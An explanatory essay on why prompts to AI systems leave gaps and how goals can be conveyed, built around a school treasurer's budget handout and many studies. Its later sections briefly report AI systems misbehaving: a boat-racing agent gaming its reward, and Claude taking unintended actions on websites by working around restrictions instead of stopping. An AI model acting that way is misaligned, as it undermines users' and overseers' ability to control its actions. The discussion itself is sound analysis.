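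In a prompt, a false reason can do more damage than a missing one because the system will act on it. Suppose the treasurer liked last year's handout because it was short but believes she liked its bullet points. She asks for bullet points and gets three pages of them. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices mostly from general beliefs about what influences people. If so, a psychology course might improve those explanations a little, but skill in writing would only make a wrong reason sound more convincing. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people can report a cause correctly when it is obvious and plausible. The treasurer knows why she wants 300 words, so the problem affects matters of taste more than practical limits.

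### Overestimating the reader

For her 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time. Listeners identified three of 120 songs (2.5%), according to a passage reproduced in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*.

The usual explanation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads and can't imagine hearing only the knocks. A prompt carries far more information than knocking does, so we can't use Newton's result to estimate the size of the error in prompts. But people who write prompts probably also overestimate how much the reader will understand. The treasurer has sat through several meetings about the after-school club, so a phrase like "the club issue" sounds complete to her. Rereading the prompt won't help much, because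 she supplies the missing background each time she reads it.

Writing lessons address this problem more directly than any other in this section, since a teacher who writes "which treaty?" in the margin is showing the student what a reader couldn't tell from the text. The student may still learn only that this essay needed the name of a treaty. AI systems also give less warning than people do, because a language model usually returns fluent text where a confused listener would frown.

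### Different words for the same thing

Even when people know what they mean, they choose different words for it. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people picked the same word less than 20% of the time. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, puts agreement on computer commands at 7% to 18%. To get rid of a file, people might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash".

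The chance that two people choose the same word is the sum of the squares of each word's share. If ten words are equally popular, it is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. The observed range is what we would see if people picked at random from about six to fourteen equally popular words. A program that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. Brennan reports that accepting twenty synonyms raised the success rate to only about 80%. It also created ambiguity, because people use the same word for different commands. In a program with just 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

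Language models have largely solved the problem of people using different words for the same thing. They treat "delete" and "get rid of" alike, and they interpreted "whole number" correctly in the experiments on students' code. Phrases with several reasonable meanings are harder. "What the club costs" could mean everything the school spends on the club, or that amount minus parents' fees.

In conversation, people deal with this by agreeing on terms. Brennan and a colleague had pairs of people who couldn't see each other sort picture cards. When the cards included several fish, a pair might agree on "the rainbow fish". Later, when only one fish was left, people kept the same term for a picture 46% to 52% of the time, although "fish" would have been enough. They were more likely to switch to the plain word with a new partner, which suggests that the longer term was an agreement between two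 particular people. Someone writing a single request has no chance to make such an agreement.

People also adopt a computer's words. In one of Brennan's experiments, people typed questions to a simulated database system that sometimes answered with a different term, such as "school" for "college". They used the new term at the next opportunity 37% of the time when the system switched without comment, and 94% of the time when it first asked whether that was what they meant. Adopting the system's words keeps the terms consistent, but it could also change the request. If an AI system's draft uses "net cost" for the club's total spending, the treasurer may start using the phrase that way too.

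Education helps here when it teaches professional terms with fixed meanings, such as "gross" and "net". A large everyday vocabulary is less useful because it gives the writer more ways to say something without making the reader more likely to pick the intended meaning.

### Finding out what you want by seeing it

Often the goal doesn't exist before the request, even in the writer's head. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models decide what counted as a good output. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants could write their own criteria, let a model suggest some, or start by marking outputs good or bad. The software then looked for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

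The participants' criteria changed as they marked outputs. Sometimes they saw a new kind of mistake and wanted a rule against it, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing rule. Two people first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, where people work out the criteria they need for judging outputs while they are already judging them.

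A clear sentence can still leave a lot open. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags in the results. One participant meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not yield Nike as an entity at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant. The first settled on the exact rule only after marking several outputs.

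Not all of this drift came from participants discovering what they wanted. Someone who moves from "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised what they needed, or may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. One participant marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. The tweet task was also someone else's project, so participants had less reason to arrive with firm views than in their own work. Because the study had only nine participants, it shows that criteria can drift but not how often they do.

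All nine were experts, and they still had this problem. Better writing wouldn't have helped either, since nobody can describe a preference they don't yet have. Wide reading might help a person imagine more of the possible results in advance. For example, few pupils attend the treasurer's club, so its cost per pupil makes it look extravagant, but she might realise this only when she sees the figure in a draft. If she had seen other schools argue over such figures, she could have asked at the start for it to be left out.

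People who discover criteria as they go can add them in later messages, but the system then has to keep track of them all. *FASTRIC* (2025) cites a 2024 test in which leading models' accuracy at following instructions fell from 87.7% in the first turn of a conversation to 70.7% in the third. Newer models may well do better.

### Why even lawyers leave gaps

Economists and lawyers have long theorized about instructions that don't cover everything. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such contracts are routinely impossible. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down the ones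 they do foresee takes time. Some terms are useless because no court could check whether the parties followed them. Parties may also leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training, but the argument about effort applies equally to prompts. Suppose the treasurer could think of 50 more instructions, each of which takes a minute to write and has a 2% chance of mattering. For each omitted instruction that matters, she will spend ten minutes correcting the handout. Writing all 50 would take 50 minutes and save her an average of 50 × 0.02 × 10, or 10 minutes, so she should leave them out. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one will matter is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These invented figures show how someone can sensibly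 leave out all 50 instructions and still expect to find something missing.

An extra instruction can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a classic result in economics about jobs in which only some tasks are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, a word limit is easy to check but fairness to both sides of a vote is not, so a system that keeps strictly to 300 words might cut the sentence that made the handout fair. The comparison is loose because nobody pays the system for each instruction it follows.

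A well-educated writer might think of more situations and describe them faster. But lawyers have years of training in this kind of writing, and the contracts they draft still have gaps.

### The old argument over programming in plain language

Computer scientists argued about giving instructions in ordinary language long before machines could follow them. According to Thorgeirsson and colleagues, the designers of COBOL, an early programming language, wanted an English-like system for people who weren't professional programmers. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known objection in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). He thought people who complained about the strictness of programming languages had mistaken a benefit for a burden, because the few simple rules of a formal notation exclude a great deal of nonsense. Ordinary language feels natural,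 he argued, because it lets us easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

He also argued that letting the machine do more of the interpreting does not necessarily reduce the person's work, because changing how two parties communicate can increase the work for both. His example was mathematics, which in his view stalled whenever people did it in words and advanced when they invented symbols.

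Biermann and Ballard (1980), in *Toward Natural Language Computation*, thought that careful design could overcome some criticisms of programming in natural language and that others might be wrong, and they built a system that accepted a limited range of English. Dijkstra suspected that machines that could be programmed in our native languages would be as hard to make as to use. Companies have since made them, and many people find them easy to use. His point about hidden faults has held up better. For example, "Summarise this school budget" is a good English sentence, but nothing in it shows that the most important fact is missing.

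However, formal notation would not have supplied that fact. A programming language can reject a line that makes no sense, but it will still run an error-free program for the wrong task. Reward functions are formal too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

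Dijkstra also blamed an educational trend away from intellectual discipline for a sharp decline in people's command of their own language, and cited the empty verbiage in scientific articles and government publications as evidence. His view is close to the modern claim about education, but the people who write such documents have usually had a great deal of schooling.

### What students left out in 1981

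In *Natural language programming* (1981), Lance Miller, a researcher at IBM, asked 14 college students with no experience of computers to imagine that they were file clerks and write instructions for a new colleague. The company had three files on its staff. Two were ordered by name and the third by employee number, so anyone who had only a name had to look up the number before using the third file. Miller then counted the necessary actions the students had left out.

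| Problem | Files needed | Actions omitted by all 14 students |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers with a superior rating | One | 1 |
| People over 50 earning more than $8 an hour | Two | 1 |
| People aged 64 or more with 20 years' experience | Two, including the numbered file | 13 |
| Technicians earning $6 or more, or unmarried people earning less than $6 | Three | 54 |
| Everyone's wages for the last pay period | One | 17 |
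| Adding a new employee's details | Three | 16 |

The fourth problem produced nearly four omissions per student. The extra files and the word "or" probably contributed. In an earlier experiment, Miller (1974) found that non-programmers did worse with "or" conditions and with negatives. Miller could not tell whether the students had a full solution in mind and failed to write it down, or had never worked one out. The students began typing almost at once and hardly revised anything, which fits the second explanation. Several had told him that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation.

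Students left out some actions because they seemed too obvious to spell out, such as finding the hourly rate in the wages problem or multiplying it by the hours worked. Their instructions also depended heavily on context, and 42% of the time a reader had to look outside a step to identify the records or lists it referred to.

These were college students, so a fairly good education did not prevent the omissions. But Miller had no less-educated group for comparison, and a human clerk could easily have filled many of the gaps. He showed about two dozen other people a fragment of instructions with two steps: see if the person's age is greater than 50, then write down the name. When he asked what to do if the person was younger, almost all replied that of course you go on to the next person, because that is what one always does.

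Miller concluded that computers faced three obstacles: people's style of giving instructions, the dependence of meaning on context, and the amount of shared knowledge readers bring. He doubted that a computer would have the necessary knowledge of words and the world any time soon, if ever.

### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered what might happen if a machine follows an incomplete instruction too literally. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes exactly as worded. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

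Norbert Wiener warned that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast or too irrevocably, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". People often quote the warning without that condition, but a chatbot that returns a draft doesn't meet it. A treasurer who asks for a summary can read it, notice that it includes the nurse's pay, and delete that detail.

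An agent that writes the handout and emails it to every family does meet it. In the earlier calculation, an instruction with a 2% chance of mattering wasn't worth spending a minute to write, because the mistake took ten minutes to fix. It becomes worth writing once the mistake would be worse than losing 50 minutes, and publishing a colleague's salary is surely worse than that. People who give agents longer tasks and check less along the way therefore have more reason to write full instructions, even if the agents are better at understanding them.

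### What a model can guess, and what it can't

Today's models are much less literal than Wiener's magic. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone hired to carry boxes across a room where a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, because everyone knows that breaking things is wrong and may lead to trouble. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A language model asked to plan the same job would very probably protect the vase without being told to.

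Part of a model's ability to guess unstated wishes comes from the text it learns to predict, which is full of people following procedures and avoiding breakages. *FASTRIC* credits two further kinds of training with teaching models to act on free-form requests. In instruction tuning, a model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In training on human feedback, it learns to produce the kind of reply that people rate highly. Its guess about an unstated wish therefore depends on what people who write such requests usually mean, what raters usually like, and what is in the conversation and any attached files.

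This removes much of Miller's third obstacle. It also weakens Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's claim that building a community's norms into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because models have picked up many norms without anyone listing them. But a model also needs to know which situation it is in, because common sense gives a different answer in each. In the vase example, the boxes might hold equipment for patients who will die without it, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

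There is also a limit to how well a model can guess what people want, however intelligent it is. Suppose a request leaves five choices open, and on each one 80% of the people who send it want the same thing. With no other information, the best guess is the most popular option each time. If the five preferences are unrelated, all five guesses are right for 0.8⁵ of people, or about 33%, and the other two thirds get at least one thing they didn't want. Real preferences tend to go together, so the true share of satisfied people might be higher. A model can beat the limit only by getting more information, for example by asking.

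So inference should work well for wishes that most people share and badly for unusual ones. The automatic rewriter that Ma and colleagues tested failed in this way. Inference should also fail when the fact is private, like Thursday's vote, or when the person hasn't yet decided. This is speculation, but if the people who wrote the training text and rated the replies were mostly well educated, the popular option might suit graduates more often. Graduates would then get closer to what they wanted from the same bare prompt, which would be easy to mistake for skill at writing prompts.

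As models get better at guessing what people want, general advice about clear writing should matter less, since a model can assume that parents want plain English. The treasurer still has to notice what is unusual about her case. A broad education might help if it has taught her how other budgets and votes work, because she can then see how hers differ. But she has known about the vote for months, so it may seem too obvious to mention.

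## Tests of incomplete requests and of other ways to convey a goal

Several research groups have tested AI models on incomplete requests, usually made by removing part of one that works. Their results show how well a model can make up for what a writer leaves out, and therefore how much a writer could gain by being more careful.

### What models guess and what they miss

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 20 requirements for each of three kinds of AI product, which explained code, gave travel advice and wrote descriptions of goods for sale. The requirements included starting with a summary and warning travellers about the weather. A typical test prompt stated only ten of a product's 20 requirements. Scripts and a language model then checked whether the output met all 20.

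On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, they met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that rate for 70.7% of requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as the weather warning. The school treasurer could probably leave out a request for clear headings, but not the instruction about lines that show one person's pay.

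These figures may overstate how well the models guess what people want. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important, so the list contains sensible, general wishes, while a real person also has some that no annotator would think of. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the one that reasons before answering guessed more requirements than the others, so newer models may do better.

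A correct guess is also less dependable than a stated instruction. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text. A treasurer who got a good handout from the bare prompt last year might get a worse one from the same prompt this year.

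Users can state every requirement, but models follow each one less reliably when there are many. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B met them 79.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues call long lists an anti-pattern, which seems too strong. If models met unstated requirements 22.6% less often than stated ones, they met at most about 77% of the unstated ones, so even stating all 19 worked better than leaving them out.

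Stating only some of the requirements worked better still. Software that searched for the best set raised Llama's average by 3.8 points and cut the length of the prompts by more than 40%. It tended to drop requirements the model met anyway. People seem to be bad at this selection, since even without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts. A general education can hardly help here, because what a model does by default changes from one version to the next.

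Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried something similar with professional work in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from people with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupations, and a typical task took an expert about seven hours. For one experiment, they cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. Experts in each occupation graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

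Some of the missing information was in the files, so a better model could have found it there. The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better, because no professionals worked from the shortened briefs. It does suggest a complete brief is hard to write. The full versions had gone through an average of five human reviews, and the graders still rated about 8% of them as underspecified.

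### When the rest of the request comes later

Many people start with a vague request and fill in the rest as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well this works. They took 600 complete requests, including programming problems, arithmetic problems and summaries, and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one at a time. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, a small language model played the user and one of 15 models, including that same small model, played the assistant.

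Models scored 39% lower on average when the request was split across several messages than when they got the complete request at the start. Splitting the requests lost little information, since models kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces arrived as a list in one message. The table shows average scores out of 100 for two OpenAI models on four of the six kinds of task.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
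|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the full list came at the start of a conversation, but only 76.6 when it came at the end. The earlier messages must have caused the drop. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. The table suggests that copying everything into a new chat and starting again is a simple remedy. This takes no skill with words, but people have to know that it helps.

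Scores fell mostly because the results became less consistent. The researchers ran each request ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile) with the bad ones (the 10th). Splitting the request lowered the scores of the good runs by 16% but more than doubled the gap between good and bad. Someone could send the same messages twice and get one excellent answer and one useless one, which must make it hard to learn from experience which prompts work.

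The experiment mainly measured the harm of supplying facts late. It is much weaker evidence about the value of reacting to a draft, because the simulated user only passed on the next piece of information and never pointed out a mistake. A treasurer who sees the nurse's pay in a draft, by contrast, can say exactly what is wrong with it. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the evidence from everyday use that going back and forth with an AI system helps.

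A few studies have repeated the test with newer models. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the method to factual questions that require several pieces of evidence. Their ten models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4, although several of the others were small or old. Splitting the question lowered scores by 17% when the models answered from memory, and by 11.7% when software used the whole conversation to search a collection of documents for them. These losses are well below 39%, but the difference may be due to the task rather than the newer models, since giving a short factual answer is different from writing a computer program.

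Scores fall similarly on real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from patients, GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on later ones. Each patient asked the questions only once and in that order, however, so the follow-ups may have been harder.

Training can probably remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to hold back its answer while information is missing. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on split requests from 44.7% to 71.7%. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the effect on their users is unknown.

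### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

A simulated user always has the missing facts and eventually provides them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a trial with 1,298 British adults. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, written by doctors, that described the reader as having a worrying symptom at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search.

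When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, while people without a chatbot did so 47% of the time, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than people without a chatbot.

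Transcripts of the conversations make it possible to see where the right answers went missing.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, after reading the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, at some point while talking to a participant | about 69% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points were lost because the right suggestion never came up, and only this part of the loss can reflect what people failed to say. At least 34 more points were lost after the right suggestion had come up.

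In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One deliberately withheld a detail to test the model's suggestions against it.

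Better prompts would not have recovered all 26 points, because some were lost through errors by the models. For example, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came from how people read the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, barely better than choosing from the suggestions at random. Knowing some medicine would surely have helped, but it is less clear that a history degree would. Prompting and judgement are not completely separate, though, since a fuller description might have produced a shorter list with fewer wrong suggestions to reject.

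The participants were not ill. They worked from a written description that included some irrelevant details, and had to decide what to pass on. A person in pain might leave out less, because the symptom is hard to ignore, or more, because nobody has written the symptoms down.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which of the ten scenarios real people would find hard. This is a good reason not to treat the 39% from Laban and Hayashi's simulations as an estimate for real users.

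*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own story and the organized case in a medical test. In a clinic, the doctor closes this gap by interviewing the patient. Doctors don't expect patients to arrive with a complete account, because patients can't know which symptoms matter. If AI systems interviewed people as well as a good doctor does, a patient's skill at describing symptoms unprompted would matter much less.

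### Describing a picture that is on the screen

Medical scenarios require people to know what is relevant. Copying a picture requires only that they describe what they see, so it gives a purer measure of how well words can steer a model. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the shortfall in a person's result into two parts:

shortfall = (best possible result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the person gets)

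A better model shrinks the first bracket. Prompting affects only the second, which the researchers call the steerability gap. To measure this gap alone, they had an image generator make a picture, then asked people to reproduce it with the same generator. A perfect copy was certainly possible, so the first bracket was zero. Jahani and colleagues also had people copy pictures, but their study could not separate the two brackets this way.

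The experiment involved ten image generators and 277 people, who had five attempts to copy each picture. Other people found 60% of the copies unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%.

Iteration helped surprisingly little. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. People's best attempts scored noticeably higher than their first, but the best of five attempts might beat the first by chance. Vafa and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or the result. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people did, so about half of the apparent learning could be luck.

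Some bad copies came from fairly good descriptions that the generator didn't follow. In 54% of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the generator made from it.

A smaller experiment with text gave similar results. Participants saw a news headline and a version of it in another style, and tried to get a language model to turn the original into the new version without using any of the words that the new version added. This rule is artificial, but it puts people in roughly the position of someone who knows what tone they want but can't name it. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and participants' last attempts were no more reliably close to the target than their first.

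### Other ways to convey a goal

These experiments mostly had people put the goal into a request by themselves. Other ways of communicating a goal differ in which part of it they convey.

| Method | What it conveys that a request may not | What it costs | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Facts the person knows but did not think to mention | At least one more exchange | Know the answers |
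| Examples | Qualities the person recognises but can't describe | Time to find one, and a risk that the system copies the wrong features | Pick one that is right in the ways that matter |
| Choices between drafts | Preferences that form only on seeing a result | Several drafts to produce and compare | Judge which is better |
| Stored context about the user | Private facts and habits | Some privacy, and mistakes when the facts are out of date | Notice what no longer applies |
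| The developer's written principles | What most users want, and what users owe to other people | The same rules for everybody | Recognise when their own case is an exception |

#### Clarifying questions

Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, compared short, bare prompts with prompts rewritten using a checklist that covered the rules to follow, the context and the form of the answer. The study also tested the bare prompts with an added instruction to ask a few short questions first. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each wrote summaries, explanations, plans and code. The bare prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8, those with the added instruction 6.67, and the checklist prompts 7.50.

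The comparison that put writing a better prompt ahead of answering questions was uneven. The bare prompt for one task was "Plan a vacation in Europe", while the checklist version specified seven days, two adults, a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. Whoever wrote the checklist version had already decided those details, so the result mainly shows that it helps to include the facts. One coding task was even harder to guess, since the bare prompt asked for "code for user input" and the full one asked for a program that checks for palindromes. Without the coding tasks, the averages are 6.00 for bare prompts, 7.06 for questions and 7.39 for the checklist, so questions gave about three quarters of the checklist's improvement over bare prompts.

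The study is small, with 24 answers of each kind, and the people who ran the prompts also scored the answers. Claude did slightly better with questions than with the checklist, but Grok did hardly better with questions than with the bare prompts, because its final answers sometimes strayed from the task.

Stronger evidence comes from a trial in Google's health app, where 802 American adults used AI to prepare for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned conversations either to an agent that gathers context before it helps or to a chatbot that used the same model with minimal instructions. The agent's conversations fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the chatbot. The agent also followed fixed steps and drew up questions for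 the doctor, so its questions to the patient may not explain the whole difference. The researchers, who all work for Google, did not test whether the appointments went better.

Because people were randomly assigned to use the agent or not, the two groups should have been equally good at prompting. The agent's users got better results because somebody at Google had thought about what an appointment requires. Clarifying questions generally shift some of the skill required from the person making the request to the system's designer.

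A question helps more when people are more divided on the choice it asks about. In the earlier example of a request with five open choices, guessing the popular option every time satisfies about 33% of people. Asking about any one of these choices raises that to 41%, and asking about three raises it to 64%. A question about a choice that divides people evenly would double the share who get what they want. A good interviewer therefore asks only about choices on which people differ.

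Being asked questions would help the treasurer. She didn't think to mention Thursday's vote, but if the system asked what the parents will use the summary for, she could answer at once. The system could ask this without knowing anything about the vote. Questions would not help with a preference she hasn't formed yet, and poor ones about fonts and bullet points would not help her at all.

#### Examples and drafts

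An example can convey tacit knowledge that a description would leave out. If the treasurer attaches a handout that parents liked, the system can imitate a tone she couldn't define. But the handout alone doesn't show which features she liked. If it ran to two pages because the school had two votes that year, she may get two pages again. A second example with the same tone but a different length would make that less likely. She could also say in a sentence what to copy, but then she again faces some of the difficulty of writing a request.

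Choosing between drafts requires even less description. In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues recruited 500 people to copy pictures with an old image generator. Everyone began with a written prompt, then some people kept rewriting their prompts while others chose between the current picture and two variations of it. The researchers also trained a version of the software to suggest more useful variations. The table shows how much the pictures' similarity to the target, as measured by software, improved from first to last.

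| Method | Ordinary pictures | Abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing between variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing between variations from the trained software | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Choosing from the trained software's suggestions improved the pictures more than twice as much as rewriting did, though this doesn't mean that the final pictures were twice as good. A single small model from 2022 produced all the pictures, and the method might help less with a generator that follows prompts better.

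The remaining skill is judgement, which may be more evenly spread than skill with words. The professional artists in Eisenmann and colleagues' study were no better than laypeople at choosing among images, although the images were very similar. But people in these experiments had the target in front of them. The treasurer has to compare two drafts by imagining how a parent would read them, a skill close to what writing teachers try to develop.

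#### Stored context and standing principles

A system with access to the treasurer's email and earlier chats might find out about the vote without her help. Such access can supply private facts that a model can't guess, including those a person considers too obvious to mention. But the system still has to find the right fact when it needs it. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether personal agents still use earlier evidence as a conversation grows and after software condenses it to save space. GPT-5 relied on the right evidence at all three stages in 76 of 100 cases. Models that anyone can download declined more, and by more varied amounts.

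Stored facts can also mislead a system. If last year's vote was about the library, a system that remembers it could write a persuasive handout on the wrong subject. Stored facts about the user pose a subtler risk. In the MIT experiment on imaginary users' biographies, models gave less accurate answers when the biography mentioned little education. A system that remembers a user's limited schooling could therefore give less accurate answers in every conversation, however well the person writes.

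Developers also set standing rules that apply to every request. Anthropic has published a long document of such rules for Claude, called a constitution, and OpenAI has one called the Model Spec. Firms that build products on these models add their own rules, such as telling a travel assistant never to make bookings. Standing rules can protect people who have no say in the prompt. A rule about personal information would protect the nurse even if the treasurer forgot her. The treasurer's questions, examples and stored emails might not, because they would all reflect what the treasurer cares about.

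But a general rule doesn't fit every case. Some schools publish salaries deliberately, and their treasurer would have to notice that the summary had left salaries out and ask for them, which may be difficult if she doesn't know the rule exists. Knowing a system's defaults is useful, like knowing a colleague's habits, and people probably learn them more from using the system than from a degree.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

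All these methods help a system work out what a person wants. It may work that out correctly and still do something else.

Yang and colleagues' results contain a mild version of this. A model that follows an instruction 98.7% of the time when it stands alone evidently understands it, so unclear wording is unlikely to be the main reason the model misses the same instruction in a list of 19, although some of the requirements did conflict. Similarly, graders of the professional tasks in *GDPval* rated 89% of the briefs as well specified, yet their most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

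Those failures look like lapses, and better models should make fewer of them. Cases in which a system finds a way past a limit are more worrying. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The user's wording is probably not to blame when a system does this, though some of these cases may have been misunderstandings, since a model can misjudge how far a restriction extends.

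To find out whether a system misunderstands an instruction or understands it but doesn't follow it, a person can ask the system, before it starts, to say what the instruction forbids. If it answers wrongly, the person should rewrite the instruction. If it answers correctly and then breaks the rule, rewriting will probably help little. Suppose the treasurer tells an agent to wait for her approval before it emails the parents. A clearer sentence will help if the agent might misread her, but if it might understand her and send the email regardless, she should not give it access to the mailing list until she has read the handout.
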